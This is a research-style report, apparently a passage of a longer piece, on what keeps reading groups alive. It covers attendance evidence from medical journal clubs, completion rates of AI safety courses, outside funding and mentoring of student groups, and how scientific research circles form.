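In a 1995 study of internal medicine journal clubs, Sidorov counted a club as successful if more than half of its residents usually attended and it had run continuously for at least two years. Moro and Bhandari report that clubs in the study had higher attendance and lasted longer if they required attendance and provided food. *Journal clubs in Australian medical schools* describes small groups as the strongest predictor in the study, but says other reviews found no effect of size. *Model for implementation of a modern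 journal club* lists small training programs, rather than small groups, among the predictors of success. The difference matters because a large program can split its residents into small groups.

Alguire found in *A review of journal clubs in postgraduate medical education* (1998) that long-lived clubs with high attendance tended to require attendance, offer food and have a program director who thought the club was important. But studies had not shown that teaching residents to appraise papers made them read more.

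*An Analysis of Successful Features of Anesthesiology Journal Clubs* (Brzezinski, Sawatzki and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed recent survey. It went to the directors of 117 US training programs. Eighty replied, and 77 of their programs had a journal club. Of the clubs whose age was reported, 93% were more than two years old. Although 69% of the clubs required attendance and 89% recorded it, on average only 49.7% of a program's residents attended.

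By Sidorov's definition, 36 of 73 clubs were successful. Only five of the 73 had failed to last two years, so nearly all the unsuccessful clubs fell short on attendance. The table compares clubs with and without each feature, using the survey's counts.

| Feature | Successful clubs among those with it | Successful clubs among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| Required attendance | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
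| Free food | 24 of 45 (53%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 21 of 31 (68%) | 15 of 42 (36%) |
| At least five senior doctors present | 22 of 37 (59%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Meetings once a month or less | 35 of 62 (56%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |

After adjusting for other features, Brzezinski and colleagues found that required attendance multiplied the odds of success by 6.9 and free food by 5.5. Both estimates are very imprecise, with plausible values from 1.4 to 35 for required attendance and from 1.1 to 28 for food. Food made no clear difference before the adjustment, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. An organizer who can afford food should probably still buy it, but this survey is weak evidence that food raises attendance.

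After adjustment, attendance was about 12 percentage points higher at monthly clubs than at the nine clubs that met several times a month, none of which was successful. Most reading groups meet weekly, which can still give members more time to discuss papers even if attendance rates are lower. Over a twelve-week term, a member who comes to 40% of weekly meetings attends about five, while one who comes to 60% of monthly meetings attends about two.

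### Orthopaedics and other specialties

Attendance seems to be much higher in orthopaedics. Moro and Bhandari describe a 2000 survey by Greene with responses from 149 North American training programs. Between 80% and 100% of residents attended at 59% of the programs, and between 60% and 80% attended at another 36%. The midpoints of these ranges give an average of about 80%. Half the meetings included a full meal, and 31% took place in a senior doctor's home.

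Some of the attendance gap between orthopaedics and anesthesiology may come from differences in measurement. Brzezinski and colleagues divided usual attendance by everyone enrolled, including residents on leave or working elsewhere. The orthopaedic programs rated their own attendance, and some may have considered only residents who were free to come.

*What Makes Journal Club Effective?* (Campbell, Kang and Bishop, 2018), a later survey, collected opinions from 204 orthopaedic residents and senior doctors. About 72% thought mandatory attendance made a club more effective, 81% favoured monthly meetings and 87% wanted residents to present the papers. Because these are opinions, they don't establish whether the practices work.

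*Journal Club in Residency Education* (Gottlieb, King and colleagues, 2018), a review of 67 articles for emergency medicine, recommends monthly evening sessions away from the hospital, with food and mandatory attendance. It puts average attendance at about 60% in many programs, even though more than half of programs in several specialties require attendance. It also cites a survey in which 63% of anesthesiology residents said they would prefer voluntary attendance.

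*The importance of appraising articles and conducting psychiatric journal clubs* describes a typical psychiatric journal club as meeting for an hour a week and including everyone from medical students to professors. It doesn't give attendance figures, but a weekly club is evidently practical in some hospitals.

*The Sweet Hour* describes a club that improved its attendance without requiring it. The organizers first moved the club to an optional noon session, then dropped the advance reading and invited guest speakers to critique the studies, and finally added a worksheet to each session. Attendance tended to rise with each round of changes. The club had no comparison group, but dropping the advance reading resembles the practice at UBC, where members read silently during meetings. Members have less reason to skip a meeting if they aren't expected to have read anything beforehand.

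### What carries over from hospitals

Journal clubs last partly because permanent staff have to schedule them, an arrangement student groups can't copy. Senior doctors alone organized 44% of the anesthesiology clubs, while residents alone organized about 1%. Moro and Bhandari note that US accreditation rules require internal medicine residents to take part in a journal club. A club can therefore lose half its audience and still meet the next month, while a student group with the same attendance might lose its organizer as well.

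The two parts of Sidorov's definition can also conflict. *Implementing a successful journal club in an anesthesiology residency program* cites earlier research in which clubs that presented only original research articles lasted longer but had lower attendance. Technical reading groups usually discuss original research articles too.

The surveys also relied on directors to report on their own programs, and directors whose clubs had failed may have been less likely to reply. The results are correlations. A director who cares about the club may require attendance, order dinner and persuade colleagues to come, so any one of these could appear to work because of the others. In the anesthesiology survey, however, directors of successful clubs were no more likely than other directors to rate the club as important.

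A hospital employs its residents, so it can reprimand one who never attends. A student organizer has only milder incentives, such as a certificate, a place on the course or a deposit. But hospitals seem to enforce their rules loosely, since so many residents miss meetings that are supposed to be mandatory. A clear expectation may improve attendance even when nobody punishes absence, though these surveys don't show whether the expectation or the threat of punishment is responsible.

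### A course with a deposit

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course, combined several of these methods. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person on 14 Saturdays, from 9.30 a.m. to 5 p.m., and studied for about three and a half hours during the week. They programmed in pairs, changing partners each week, and spent the last three weeks on a project. A teaching assistant helped them remotely.

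The organizers chose 21 of 46 applicants based on written applications, without interviews. Each participant paid a A$150 deposit and got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) finished. With so few people, the long-run completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

The deposit cost the organizers almost nothing, because the A$300 that the two people who didn't finish would have forfeited was enough to cover the A$285 in A$15 bonuses. It was also a small incentive, since participants had to spend about 75 hours in Saturday sessions to get the money back, or roughly A$2 an hour. If the deposit helped, it was probably because people dislike losing money they have already paid, or because those unsure about the course didn't apply or accept a place.

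The 19 people who finished estimated that they would have had a 42% chance, on average, of completing the curriculum alone. The gap between 42% and 90% is not a good estimate of TARA's effect. Only finishers answered the final survey, they were guessing, and people who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate what they could have done without it. The question was also about the whole curriculum of ARENA, a full-time course in technical AI safety. TARA covered only part of that curriculum, so completing all of it alone would have been a bigger task than finishing TARA.

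The round cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant and A$994 per finisher. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* warns that the cost would have been much higher without volunteer organizers and free venues. Teaching is a large expense. In August 2026, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* advertised a teaching post at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which would come to about A$14,600 for one teacher over a 14-week round. A reading group could adopt TARA's deposit and attendance rule without hiring a teacher, but these are only the cheapest part of the program.

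TARA expanded in 2026. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports about 75 accepted participants in six cities for the first round. TARA told applicants that in-person attendance was mandatory. Broeren's summary of results later that year covers satisfaction and careers but doesn't give a completion rate, so it's unclear whether the 90% completion rate held up in a larger programme.

### Courses that ask for less

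AI Safety Collab helps local groups run an eight-week introductory course, followed by an optional four-week project. In 2025 it advertised a completion rate of 63% from earlier rounds. That figure appears to come from AIS Collab Germany's summer 2024 round, in which 38 of the 60 people who attended at least one session completed the course (63%). In winter 2023, 30 of 63 did (48%). The combined rate for the two rounds is 55%.

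The rates are much lower if they include people who never came. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended a session, and about a quarter of all applicants finished. In summer 2024, the organizers accepted 82 of 83 applicants, and 46% of the 82 finished.

Weekly attendance fell from about 90% to 40% in the winter round. In the summer it fell from 78% to 38%, then recovered to 48% at the end. If the summer percentages refer to the 60 people who ever attended, more people completed the course than came to its last session. The 2025 round was far larger, with 236 people assigned to groups, but the German report leaves its attendance and completion figures blank.

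At BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, 67% of participants attended the eighth session of the June 2024 course, compared with 71% in the March round (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Jones suspects that an extra week of material caused the fall. But 50% submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. BlueDot's courses have since become shorter, and its beginner course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. The 2024 attendance figures appear to be the latest BlueDot has published in such detail.

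| Course | Format | Selection | Commitment device | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, eighth round | Full-time | 30 offers to 571 applicants | Full-time participation | 26 of 27 (96%) |
| TARA, 2025 | 14 Saturdays in person | 21 of 46 applicants | Deposit, attendance rule, required project | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | Weekly groups, mostly online | 82 of 83 applicants | Certificate | 38 of 60 (63%) |
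| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | Weekly groups, mostly online | Nearly all applicants | Certificate | 30 of 63 (48%) |
| BlueDot, June 2024 | Weekly online groups, then a project | By application | Project deadline and weekly goals | 67% at session eight; 50% submitted a project |

The courses also define completion differently. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, requires 80% attendance and a final project or equivalent contribution for a certificate. Under that attendance rule, TARA's participants would have had to attend 12 Saturdays instead of 10, and fewer might have finished.

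### How much selection could explain

The strictest courses in the table also turned away the most people, which could explain much of the difference in completion even if the format had no effect. Suppose 40 people apply to a course. Twenty are keen and have a 95% chance of finishing, and twenty are curious and have a 35% chance, whatever the format. A course that admits everyone will have about 26 finishers, or 65%. A course that admits 18 keen applicants and two curious ones will have about 18 finishers out of 20, or 89%.

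These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is close to the real one between AIS Collab Germany's summer round and TARA. The selective course has a much higher completion rate, but eight fewer people finish it because it turned away people who would have completed it.

TARA's organizers are unlikely to have identified the keenest applicants so accurately from written forms. But applicants also select themselves, and anyone who applied to spend 14 Saturdays programming was probably more committed than the average person who signs up for a weekly online discussion. ARENA was very selective, making offers to about 5% of applicants, and only one of the 27 people who started left early.

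The material may matter too, since Georgia Tech's technical cohorts shrank far more than the policy cohorts run by the same group.

A randomized trial could show whether deposits raise completion or just screen out less committed people. Organizers would offer places to everyone they wanted, ask a random half for a deposit, and compare completion among all those offered a place, including any who refused to pay. Without the refusers, the deposit group would contain only people keen enough to pay. Reliably detecting a rise from 63% to 80% would take a little over 100 people in each half, and AI Safety Collab's 2025 round was large enough for that.

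### Size, time, roles and deadlines

In a group of six, people notice who is missing and everyone gets a chance to speak, while a member of a group of thirty can disappear without any awkwardness. But two or three departures can leave a small group with too few people to continue. This happened to some of BlueDot's cohorts in 2024, and the organizers had to disband them and move people to other groups, sometimes with a different meeting time. Moro and Bhandari recommend 10 to 12 people for a journal club discussion. The evidence on size is correlational and mixed. In the anesthesiology survey, a third of directors named a large number of participants as a mark of success.

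**A fixed time** lets members keep the slot free, so they don't have to decide each week whether to come. Gottlieb and colleagues report that several programs found set days and times helped attendance. The choice of slot may matter as much as its regularity. Brzezinski and colleagues suggest that morning clubs had lower attendance because they clashed with surgery, and TARA chose Saturdays so that people with jobs could come. In the closest randomized trial, by Baker and colleagues, students who could schedule when to watch lectures did better on the first quiz, but they were scheduling their own study, not a meeting with other people.

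**Assigned roles.** A member who is presenting will almost certainly come, and may feel obliged to support the next week's presenter. If eight members take turns, each presents only once every eight weeks. Adding a critic and a note-taker would give each member a role about every three weeks. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a study in which clubs whose members helped to plan and lead sessions had higher attendance. The anesthesiology survey found no clear link between success and who organized, chose or presented the papers, but residents presented in all but four clubs, so it could hardly have detected an effect of having residents present.

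Roles that depend on other people can also fail. TARA put participants in pairs, so each had a partner who would notice an absence, but some people were not fully engaged, and some felt held back by a mismatch in skill. One exercise in the large MOOC trial by Kizilcec and colleagues had students choose someone to hold them accountable, and it didn't raise completion. That person was not necessarily taking the course, so we can't infer much from this result about co-presenters, who need each other's slides.

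**Shared deadlines.** People often postpone work that has no deadline, and when the group sets one, others will see whether they met it. BlueDot's project submission rate rose from 36% to 50% after the organizers kept participants in the same cohort for the project phase, gave them templates, and had them set weekly goals and report on their progress. Many participants said this accountability was the main benefit of the project sessions. Any of these changes, or a keener set of participants, could explain the rise.

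Participants also seem unlikely to do a project unless it is part of the course. AIS Collab Germany received fewer than five projects from 63 participants in one round and two from 60 in the next, and at UBC nobody did the optional project. At TARA, where participants had to complete a project to get their deposit back, 19 of 21 did. TARA also gave them three Saturdays to work on it, so the time may have mattered more than the requirement.

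### What strict rules cost

Strict rules exclude some of the people a reading group most wants to reach. A student who has just heard of AI alignment doesn't know whether it is worth 14 Saturdays, and finding out is a good reason to come to a meeting. Someone who works weekends or looks after children may be as interested as other applicants but unable to promise ten sessions. A deposit of A$150 is a bigger sacrifice for a student than for a software engineer. BlueDot Impact considered charging participants in advance but decided against it, according to its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

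Easy admission may bring in people who would not otherwise have studied the subject. In AIS Collab Germany's surveys, about half of the winter respondents and a quarter of the summer ones said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. But only about 18 people replied in winter and about 8 in summer, so the summer figure represents about two people.

A strict format can still suit people with jobs. Nearly half of TARA's first participants worked full-time, and a Saturday course suits them better than a full-time one abroad. Almost nobody with an ordinary job can attend a drop-in group that meets at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, even though it has no entry requirements.

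For a small campus group, the greater danger may be turning away too many people. If a deposit deters seven of twelve interested students, the remaining five may be very reliable, but two absences would leave only three people at a meeting. Requiring attendance can also make meetings less appealing. Moro and Bhandari warn that trainees may come to see a mandatory club as an imposition, and suggest letting them set some of the rules.

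An organizer could keep the first two or three meetings open and then ask people to commit to the next six if they want to continue. Newcomers could find out whether they liked the group before promising anything, and many of those who leave early would do so before anyone was relying on them. Members could agree on the attendance rule and divide up the presentations at the same meeting. If they wanted a deposit, the organizer could set it at the price of a few coffees and waive it for anyone who asked.

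## Do money and mentoring from outside keep groups alive?

Many organizers get help from charities, which offer mentors, advice, and money for food and events. Most organizers who receive this help value it, and some say their group would not exist without it. But nobody appears to have compared how long supported and unsupported groups last, so it is unclear whether the help extends a group's life or mostly reaches groups that would have lasted anyway.

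### Who has provided the support

Support for AI safety groups grew largely out of support for effective altruism groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran an accelerator for new university groups. CEA's *Retrospective* reports that 63 groups in 21 countries completed the autumn 2022 round, and that 104 of their 112 organizers received a stipend. The spring 2023 round had only 27 groups. FTX collapsed during the autumn round, but the drop had other likely causes. About a fifth of the autumn participants had more experience than CEA intended, and CEA later moved such organizers to a separate programme. It also expected more groups to join the following autumn than in the spring.

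Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, started its own programme for university organizers in 2022. According to Bergal and Zabel, who worked there, the programme paid for organizers' time and group expenses at any university in the world but offered no mentoring. By August 2022 it had evaluated 78 organizers directly and offered funding to 47. In *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, the EA Infrastructure Fund then directed organizers to Open Philanthropy and CEA instead.

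Open Philanthropy later withdrew in two steps. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates and leave effective altruism groups to CEA. In July 2025 it handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, which it thought could give organizers more active support. Kairos is a non-profit that began as a CEA project and became independent in August 2024. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) promised similar levels of funding under a new programme in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The table shows how the terms for US organizers changed.

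| Terms | Undergraduates' pay | Graduate students' pay | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, early terms | $45,000–$80,000 a year full-time, less for part-time | $60,000–$95,000 a year full-time, less for part-time | Commonly $2,000–$40,000 a year |
| Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | None | $25–$32 an hour | Commonly $2,000–$10,000 a year |
| Covarrubias and Topaz, from July 2025 | None | Stipends for some | $500 to start, then an agreed budget |

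Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. The 15 probably refers to an early pilot, because the first round that Kairos ran independently had 35 organizers from 31 groups (CEA Groups Team, 2024, *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?*).

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Besides supporting student groups, Kairos runs a large research mentoring programme, career workshops and a residency, and plans an incubator for new organizations, so only part of the money will go to student groups. It is expanding its work with groups partly because it thinks its most promising participants now start contributing within months. It plans to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups, start groups at more top universities, and set up residencies where organizers can learn from and help other groups. Kairos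 also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which is considering lending experienced organizers to new groups to do some of the early work.

### What an organizer receives

Organizers in CEA's accelerator rated mentoring as the most valuable part. They spoke to an experienced organizer every week for one to three months, then every two weeks until the end of term. Mentors commented on their plans, helped with practical problems and gave emotional support. Pathfinder offers similar calls, and Topaz usually asks mentors to have at least a year's experience running a university group.

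Pathfinder gives each new group $500, and the mentor helps the organizer draft a longer-term budget. Groups without a legal entity receive the money on a card with a spending limit, through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This should simplify organizers' taxes and may make handovers easier, since the group's money isn't in a graduating student's bank account. The sums can be small; between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA gave 52 effective altruism groups a total of $122,077 for expenses, an average of about $2,350.

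Organizers can also use dozens of articles on running a group, although participants in CEA's accelerator used some of its templates less than CEA expected. Organizers can meet one another through workshops, a Slack channel and online chats. In January 2024, CEA brought 37 organizers together for three days to build their skills and restore their motivation, which may matter most to someone running a group alone.

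Lucy and Josh joined Pathfinder's predecessor before their first term at the University of British Columbia. They say it helped them plan, apply for funding and set up systems, and they advise other organizers to join. New organizers who join can learn the job from the programme even when the previous organizer left no notes.

However, these programmes mainly prepare organizers for the start of term, while many groups are most at risk at the end of the academic year. CEA calls incomplete handover a common problem, and paid Antonio to study it and write templates for succession meetings and training new organizers. Mentors might prevent more closures by asking in February who will run the group in September than by helping to plan the September launch, but nobody seems to have tested this.

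### Does paying organizers help?

The best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys of organizers it had funded. Rose reports that stipends increased organizers' motivation, hours and self-rated effectiveness, and that some could not have organized without a stipend. Rose describes the average effect as substantive but not enormous, and gives no figures. Open Philanthropy was also asking respondents to judge the value of its own funding.

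Organizers' accounts differ on how much money helps. In a reply to CEA (2024), a student running a group alone said that a part-time grant was the most important factor in making the group possible, and that without it they would probably have had to take a job. But a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that the money had not made them take the role more seriously. They also doubted that it made most organizers work much longer, since most came from wealthy families.

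Both accounts could be right if pay mainly matters to students who would otherwise need a job. Another reply to CEA cited a survey in which 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. The former Columbia president proposed paying organizers according to need, and CEA had considered doing so after the autumn 2022 accelerator. This would help poorer students without paying people who would have organized for free.

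Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates to organize groups. Its surveys had found that other students often viewed the stipends negatively and that some organizers were reluctant to mention them. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend being paid. One commenter, Habryka, objected that dropping a cost-effective grant to look frugal wastes money. Another, David T, replied that paid organizers may do more work and still not be worth the cost, especially if their pay puts off the students the group wants to recruit.

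In 2022, Bergal and Zabel thought that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median. For someone working ten hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would cost $4,500, or $90,000 for each additional very strong group. But they judged a group's strength by how many promising people it helped, so a funder can't use the calculation to decide how much to pay to keep a small group meeting.

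Pay could make a potential successor more likely to accept the job. But if the funding stops, the next organizer has to do the same work for free, and may be less willing because the previous one was paid. Paying people for specific tasks may carry less of this risk. Yixiong and Parv think stipends for course facilitators are a worthwhile way to attract qualified people.

### Do supported groups last longer?

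In Moss's 2019 survey, the median full-time organizer gave their group a 61–70% chance of continuing after the current leaders left, compared with 51–60% for part-time organizers. Only 16 organizers were full-time, and these estimates were forecasts. Moss suggests that perhaps only organizers of the most successful groups go full-time, in which case a group's success would lead to the full-time post, rather than the other way round.

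The survey's data on grants are even weaker. Of the 21 groups that were almost certain they would continue, four had a CEA grant. Across the whole survey, 17 of 176 groups had one, so about two of the 21 would have one by chance alone.

CEA asked organizers in the autumn 2022 accelerator how their term would have gone without it. Only 20 of the 112 organizers answered, so their answers may not be typical. Ten said the term would have been the same or very similar. Six said they wouldn't have run an introductory course, and three said they wouldn't have been organizers. Almost all would have felt less supported or less confident. For half of them, the accelerator seems to have affected how they felt about the work more than what their group did. Feeling supported might still stop an organizer from giving up.

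In answer to another question, 94% of 54 organizers said they would run the course again. That was promising for the next year, but many of them would graduate soon afterwards. Most groups that joined the accelerator in 2021 and 2022 still had someone to answer the 2022 census, but nobody seems to have published a later follow-up of them, or any follow-up of the groups in Kairos's programmes. Kairos has identified about 80 former participants who now work full-time in AI safety, but that number doesn't show which groups still meet. On the Pathfinder website, an organizer in Brazil says their group probably wouldn't exist without the programme, but Pathfinder chose which testimonials to publish.

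The most encouraging results come from ten prominent US and UK universities where CEA tried closer support in 2024. Mentoring began in July, and organizers met in August to plan the term. According to CEA, applications to the groups' introductory courses averaged 32 that autumn, up from 14 a year earlier, when two groups received none. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEA also revived several groups at these universities, including Stanford's.

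A group's revival is more direct evidence about survival than a mentor's high rating. But CEA had no comparison group, and groups that have just had a terrible year often improve without help. Students at famous universities may also be easier to recruit. Li and colleagues report that the number of people finishing introductory courses at the closely supported universities rose from 113 in 2024 to 235 in 2025. In CEA's larger, less intensive programme, it rose from about 650 to 700. CEA added groups to both programmes during that time, so these totals don't show how much each group grew. An earlier attempt at close support ended in 2022, after organizers rated CEA's help slightly below help from other organizations.

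### A fair comparison

Even a long follow-up could overstate the benefit of outside support, because funders try to choose organizers who will do well. Bergal and Zabel looked for people who understood their subject and cared about their group. Organizers also select themselves, since someone who applies for a mentor before term is already planning ahead. Groups run by such people might last longer than others even without money or mentoring.

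A lottery would deal with both problems. A programme could accept its strongest applicants, reject those it considered unsuitable, and choose at random among the rest. Two years later, when most groups would have changed organizers at least once, researchers would check which groups in the lottery were still meeting regularly, and would visit or phone any that didn't answer emails.

One round of applications would not supply enough borderline groups for a lottery. CEA's support programme accepted 63 of 90 applicants in spring 2024 and 66 of 85 that autumn. Reliably detecting a rise in two-year survival from 60% to 80% would take about 80 groups in each half of the lottery, so CEA or Kairos would need to combine several years of borderline applicants.

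Coefficient Giving could get a rougher answer sooner by checking its old records to see whether the groups of the 47 organizers it chose to fund in 2022 outlasted those of the 31 it turned down. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would reduce selection bias, though some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere.

### Reliance on one funder

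An AI safety group may have been founded through the Seeding Initiative and may get its mentor and money for expenses from Kairos. All of this support now depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities when the two-year grant ended, a group could lose all its outside support at once. Kairos is also expanding quickly, from three staff in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the grant, and one commenter worried that it was starting too many things at the same time.

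Effective altruism groups faced a shock of this kind when FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* reports no increase in inactive groups a month later, but that was too early to see the full effect. James Herbert, replying to Leong (2024) in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, estimated that the number of people finishing introductory effective altruism courses at Dutch universities fell 27%, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023. Organizers told Herbert that students were much less interested in effective altruism but very interested in AI safety. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes also fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. These figures don't show how many groups closed, or how much of the decline came from lost money rather than damage to the movement's reputation.

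That damage may have lasted longer than the shortage of money. In 2026, a new organizer said another club had pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about effective altruism. The organizer suspected FTX was part of the reason but did not know what the concerns were.

Administrative changes can interrupt funding too. In *Important announcement for groups* (2025), CEA warned that it could not pay any grants in June and July while it separated from its parent organization. It expected the pause to affect mostly universities with terms starting around then, including some in Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which sometimes offered an alternative, had the same parent and couldn't pay new grants during the pause either, so it gave groups little protection as a second funder.

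A reading group can limit this risk by keeping its basic meeting cheap. If it loses funding of $2,350 a year, a department or students' union might replace some of the money, and members could still meet without dinner. A large programme is harder to sustain. The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew in three months from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organizations, but this took nearly full-time work from several organizers. If such a group loses its funding, it may need to stop most of its activities to save the weekly discussion.

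### Targets and pressure to agree

Funders need some way to judge groups, but organizers may start working towards whatever the funder counts. CEA's accelerator asked organizers how many members had become "highly engaged". Organizers of 27 groups reported 55 to 66 that term, but CEA's very rough guess was that only 15 to 25 of them had done so because of their group. CEA already doubted that this count was a good measure.

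*Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, 2024) gives yearly targets for each group at the ten closely supported universities, including eight new highly engaged people and 50 students finishing an introductory course. CEA asked organizers not to pursue the numbers naively. Still, an organizer hoping to renew a grant might spend an evening recruiting instead of preparing a successor. The targets also included succession plans and documented handovers, which could make organizers think more about whether the group would last.

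The former Columbia president described a more personal pressure. Three months after getting involved in effective altruism, they went to a conference and a retreat near San Francisco, where almost everyone told them that AI safety was the most important problem. They came home agreeing, but later concluded that they hadn't had time to examine the arguments. As president, they held a retreat partly because they thought good organizers were supposed to, and felt they had failed when it convinced nobody. They resigned after a year and left the movement.

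This is one person's experience, and the author suspected they were overestimating how much facilitators influence students. But someone who replied had also felt pressure to hold particular beliefs. They suggested that local groups could make this worse, because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. They proposed giving AI safety a movement of its own.

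AI safety groups now have their own funding programme, which removes one source of pressure because members already know what the group is about. They could still feel pressure to agree about how likely a catastrophe is. A student organizer defending Kairos in the comments on its announcement praised it for screening strongly for applicants who care about making AI go well. Such screening may produce committed organizers, but it could also make groups more alike. A reading group can counter this by regularly choosing papers its organizer disagrees with.

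### Cheaper support on campus

Professors, students' unions and departments might provide some of the same stability for less money. There is little direct evidence of how well this works for AI safety groups, but evidence from other settings suggests what each could contribute.

A faculty sponsor may stay at the university for decades, and can book rooms and introduce a new organizer to former members. Senior doctors helped run most of the anesthesiology journal clubs, which is an encouraging precedent, though hospitals can require members to attend. A professor who only signs a form once a year would probably help much less. At universities where nobody works on alignment, a sponsor from another field could still provide a room, but not research supervision. If the sponsor is the only person in touch with former members, a sabbatical could disrupt the group as much as an organizer's graduation.

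Official club status can give a group rooms, a bank account and small grants that don't depend on an outside charity. It doesn't keep people meeting, as the inactive club accounts at Anglia Ruskin show. It also adds elections, training and paperwork, and some universities require more members than a reading group is likely to have. Registration therefore seems most useful for a group that has trouble getting a room or has money to manage.

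Course credit would give students a stronger reason to attend, and a department might keep offering the course after the founders graduate. But a staff member would have to take responsibility for it, and the founders could leave before it is approved. Grades could also make students less willing to admit that they hadn't understood a paper. A group could avoid this by offering the introductory material for credit and keeping the weekly paper discussion voluntary, but someone would still have to organize the discussion.

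## When does a reading group become a lasting research community?

A reading group becomes a research community when its members regularly produce research together and newcomers can learn how from existing members. The community lasts if this continues after the founders leave. Sociologists who studied influential scientific groups found that they tended to have a shared research programme, an intellectual leader, an organizational leader, a place to work, and a supply of students. But most of these studies covered only successful groups, so they can't show whether failed groups lacked the same things.

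The best evidence on leaders comes from research on the deaths of eminent scientists. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators publish less and outsiders publish more on the same subject.

### How a scientific group forms

In 1972 Belver Griffith, an information scientist, and Nicholas Mullins, a sociologist, argued that small, coherent groups bring about much of the change in science. Mullins's *The development of a scientific specialty*, published the same year, traces the history of the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and who helped found molecular biology.

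Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) summarizes Mullins's four-stage model. At first, a few scientists take a similar approach to a problem, though they may not know one another. Next, some of them begin to discuss their work regularly in twos and threes, but the network is unlikely to develop further without a research breakthrough. In the third stage, a cluster forms at one or a few institutions, normally with at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students. Its members write papers together and think of themselves as a group. Finally, the students succeed elsewhere, and the subject becomes a specialty with regular ways of training and recruiting people.

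Most reading groups have barely reached the second stage. Mullins looked at four kinds of connection between scientists: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, apprenticeship, and work in the same laboratory. A weekly paper discussion offers only the first, and members usually discuss other people's research instead of their own. A group could therefore meet every week for years without getting closer to becoming a research community.

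Mullins thought the most important factor was whether the scientists shared a theoretical programme or moved from one problem to the next. They also needed money, a place to train students, and an organizational leader. The intellectual leader decides which problems are worth solving, while the organizational leader finds the rooms, money and students. One person can do both, but a group that recruits only for interest in research may lack an organizational leader, as happened at Oxford.

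According to Harvey, Mullins believed that most groups have no effect on the course of science. Even a cluster is fragile, because people come and go quickly and its work depends on their personal contacts. Harvey criticizes Mullins for generalizing from the phage group with only a few unsystematic examples, and for not explaining how some groups get money while others don't.

### Networks, circles of friends and island meetings

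Diana Crane's 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* examined looser networks of scientists who keep in touch across institutions, in two research areas, the spread of innovations and the mathematics of finite groups. Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985) recounts Crane's argument that a research area grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, because ideas spread from person to person. Crane suggested that an area can't grow without such a network.

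A reviewer, Hagstrom, objected that a straight line or an exponential curve fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. Hagstrom also suggested that areas with weak networks might be very new or in decline. If so, a dense network may be a result of growth.

Chubin preferred to think of "research circles", which have no clear boundaries or formal leaders and tend to be short-lived. Scientists sometimes belong to two or three at once, and often move between circles over a career. Chubin also lists 15 terms that researchers had used for various kinds of scientific communities, often with different meanings, which makes their findings hard to compare.

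Michael Farrell's *Collaborative Circles* (2001) is about groups of friends who did creative work together, including the Impressionist painters and the Inklings, the Oxford writers around C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien. Farrell describes seven stages: the friends meet, rebel against the authorities in their field, look for a shared vision, develop it through creative work, take on a joint project, separate, and sometimes reunite years later. Separation is a normal stage, so a circle can succeed even if it doesn't last.

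The Resilience Alliance, a group of researchers who study how ecosystems and societies cope with shocks, has lasted much longer. Parker (2025) followed it for fifteen years and describes how fun, solidarity and periods of deep concentration helped its members develop new theories, often at meetings on remote islands. According to Parker's chapter *Case Study and Methods*, its charismatic leader, the ecologist C. S. Holling, had developed a theory of how groups should interact.

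In an earlier article on the same group, published in 2012, Parker and Edward Hackett described a drawback of this closeness. Short, intense meetings helped members trust one another and think creatively, but the same bonds made scepticism harder to handle. The group also needed new members to grow, yet a larger, more varied membership could weaken the culture that made its meetings productive. A reading group might address this by keeping its introductory meetings open while a few members work on a project in a smaller group, though one case can't show this would work.

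### Which studies included failures?

In *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, Murray (1994) tested the Griffith–Mullins theory on linguists and deliberately included leading theorists around whom no group had formed. After comparing cases that ranged from isolated scholars to groups that dominated whole disciplines, Murray simplified the theory.

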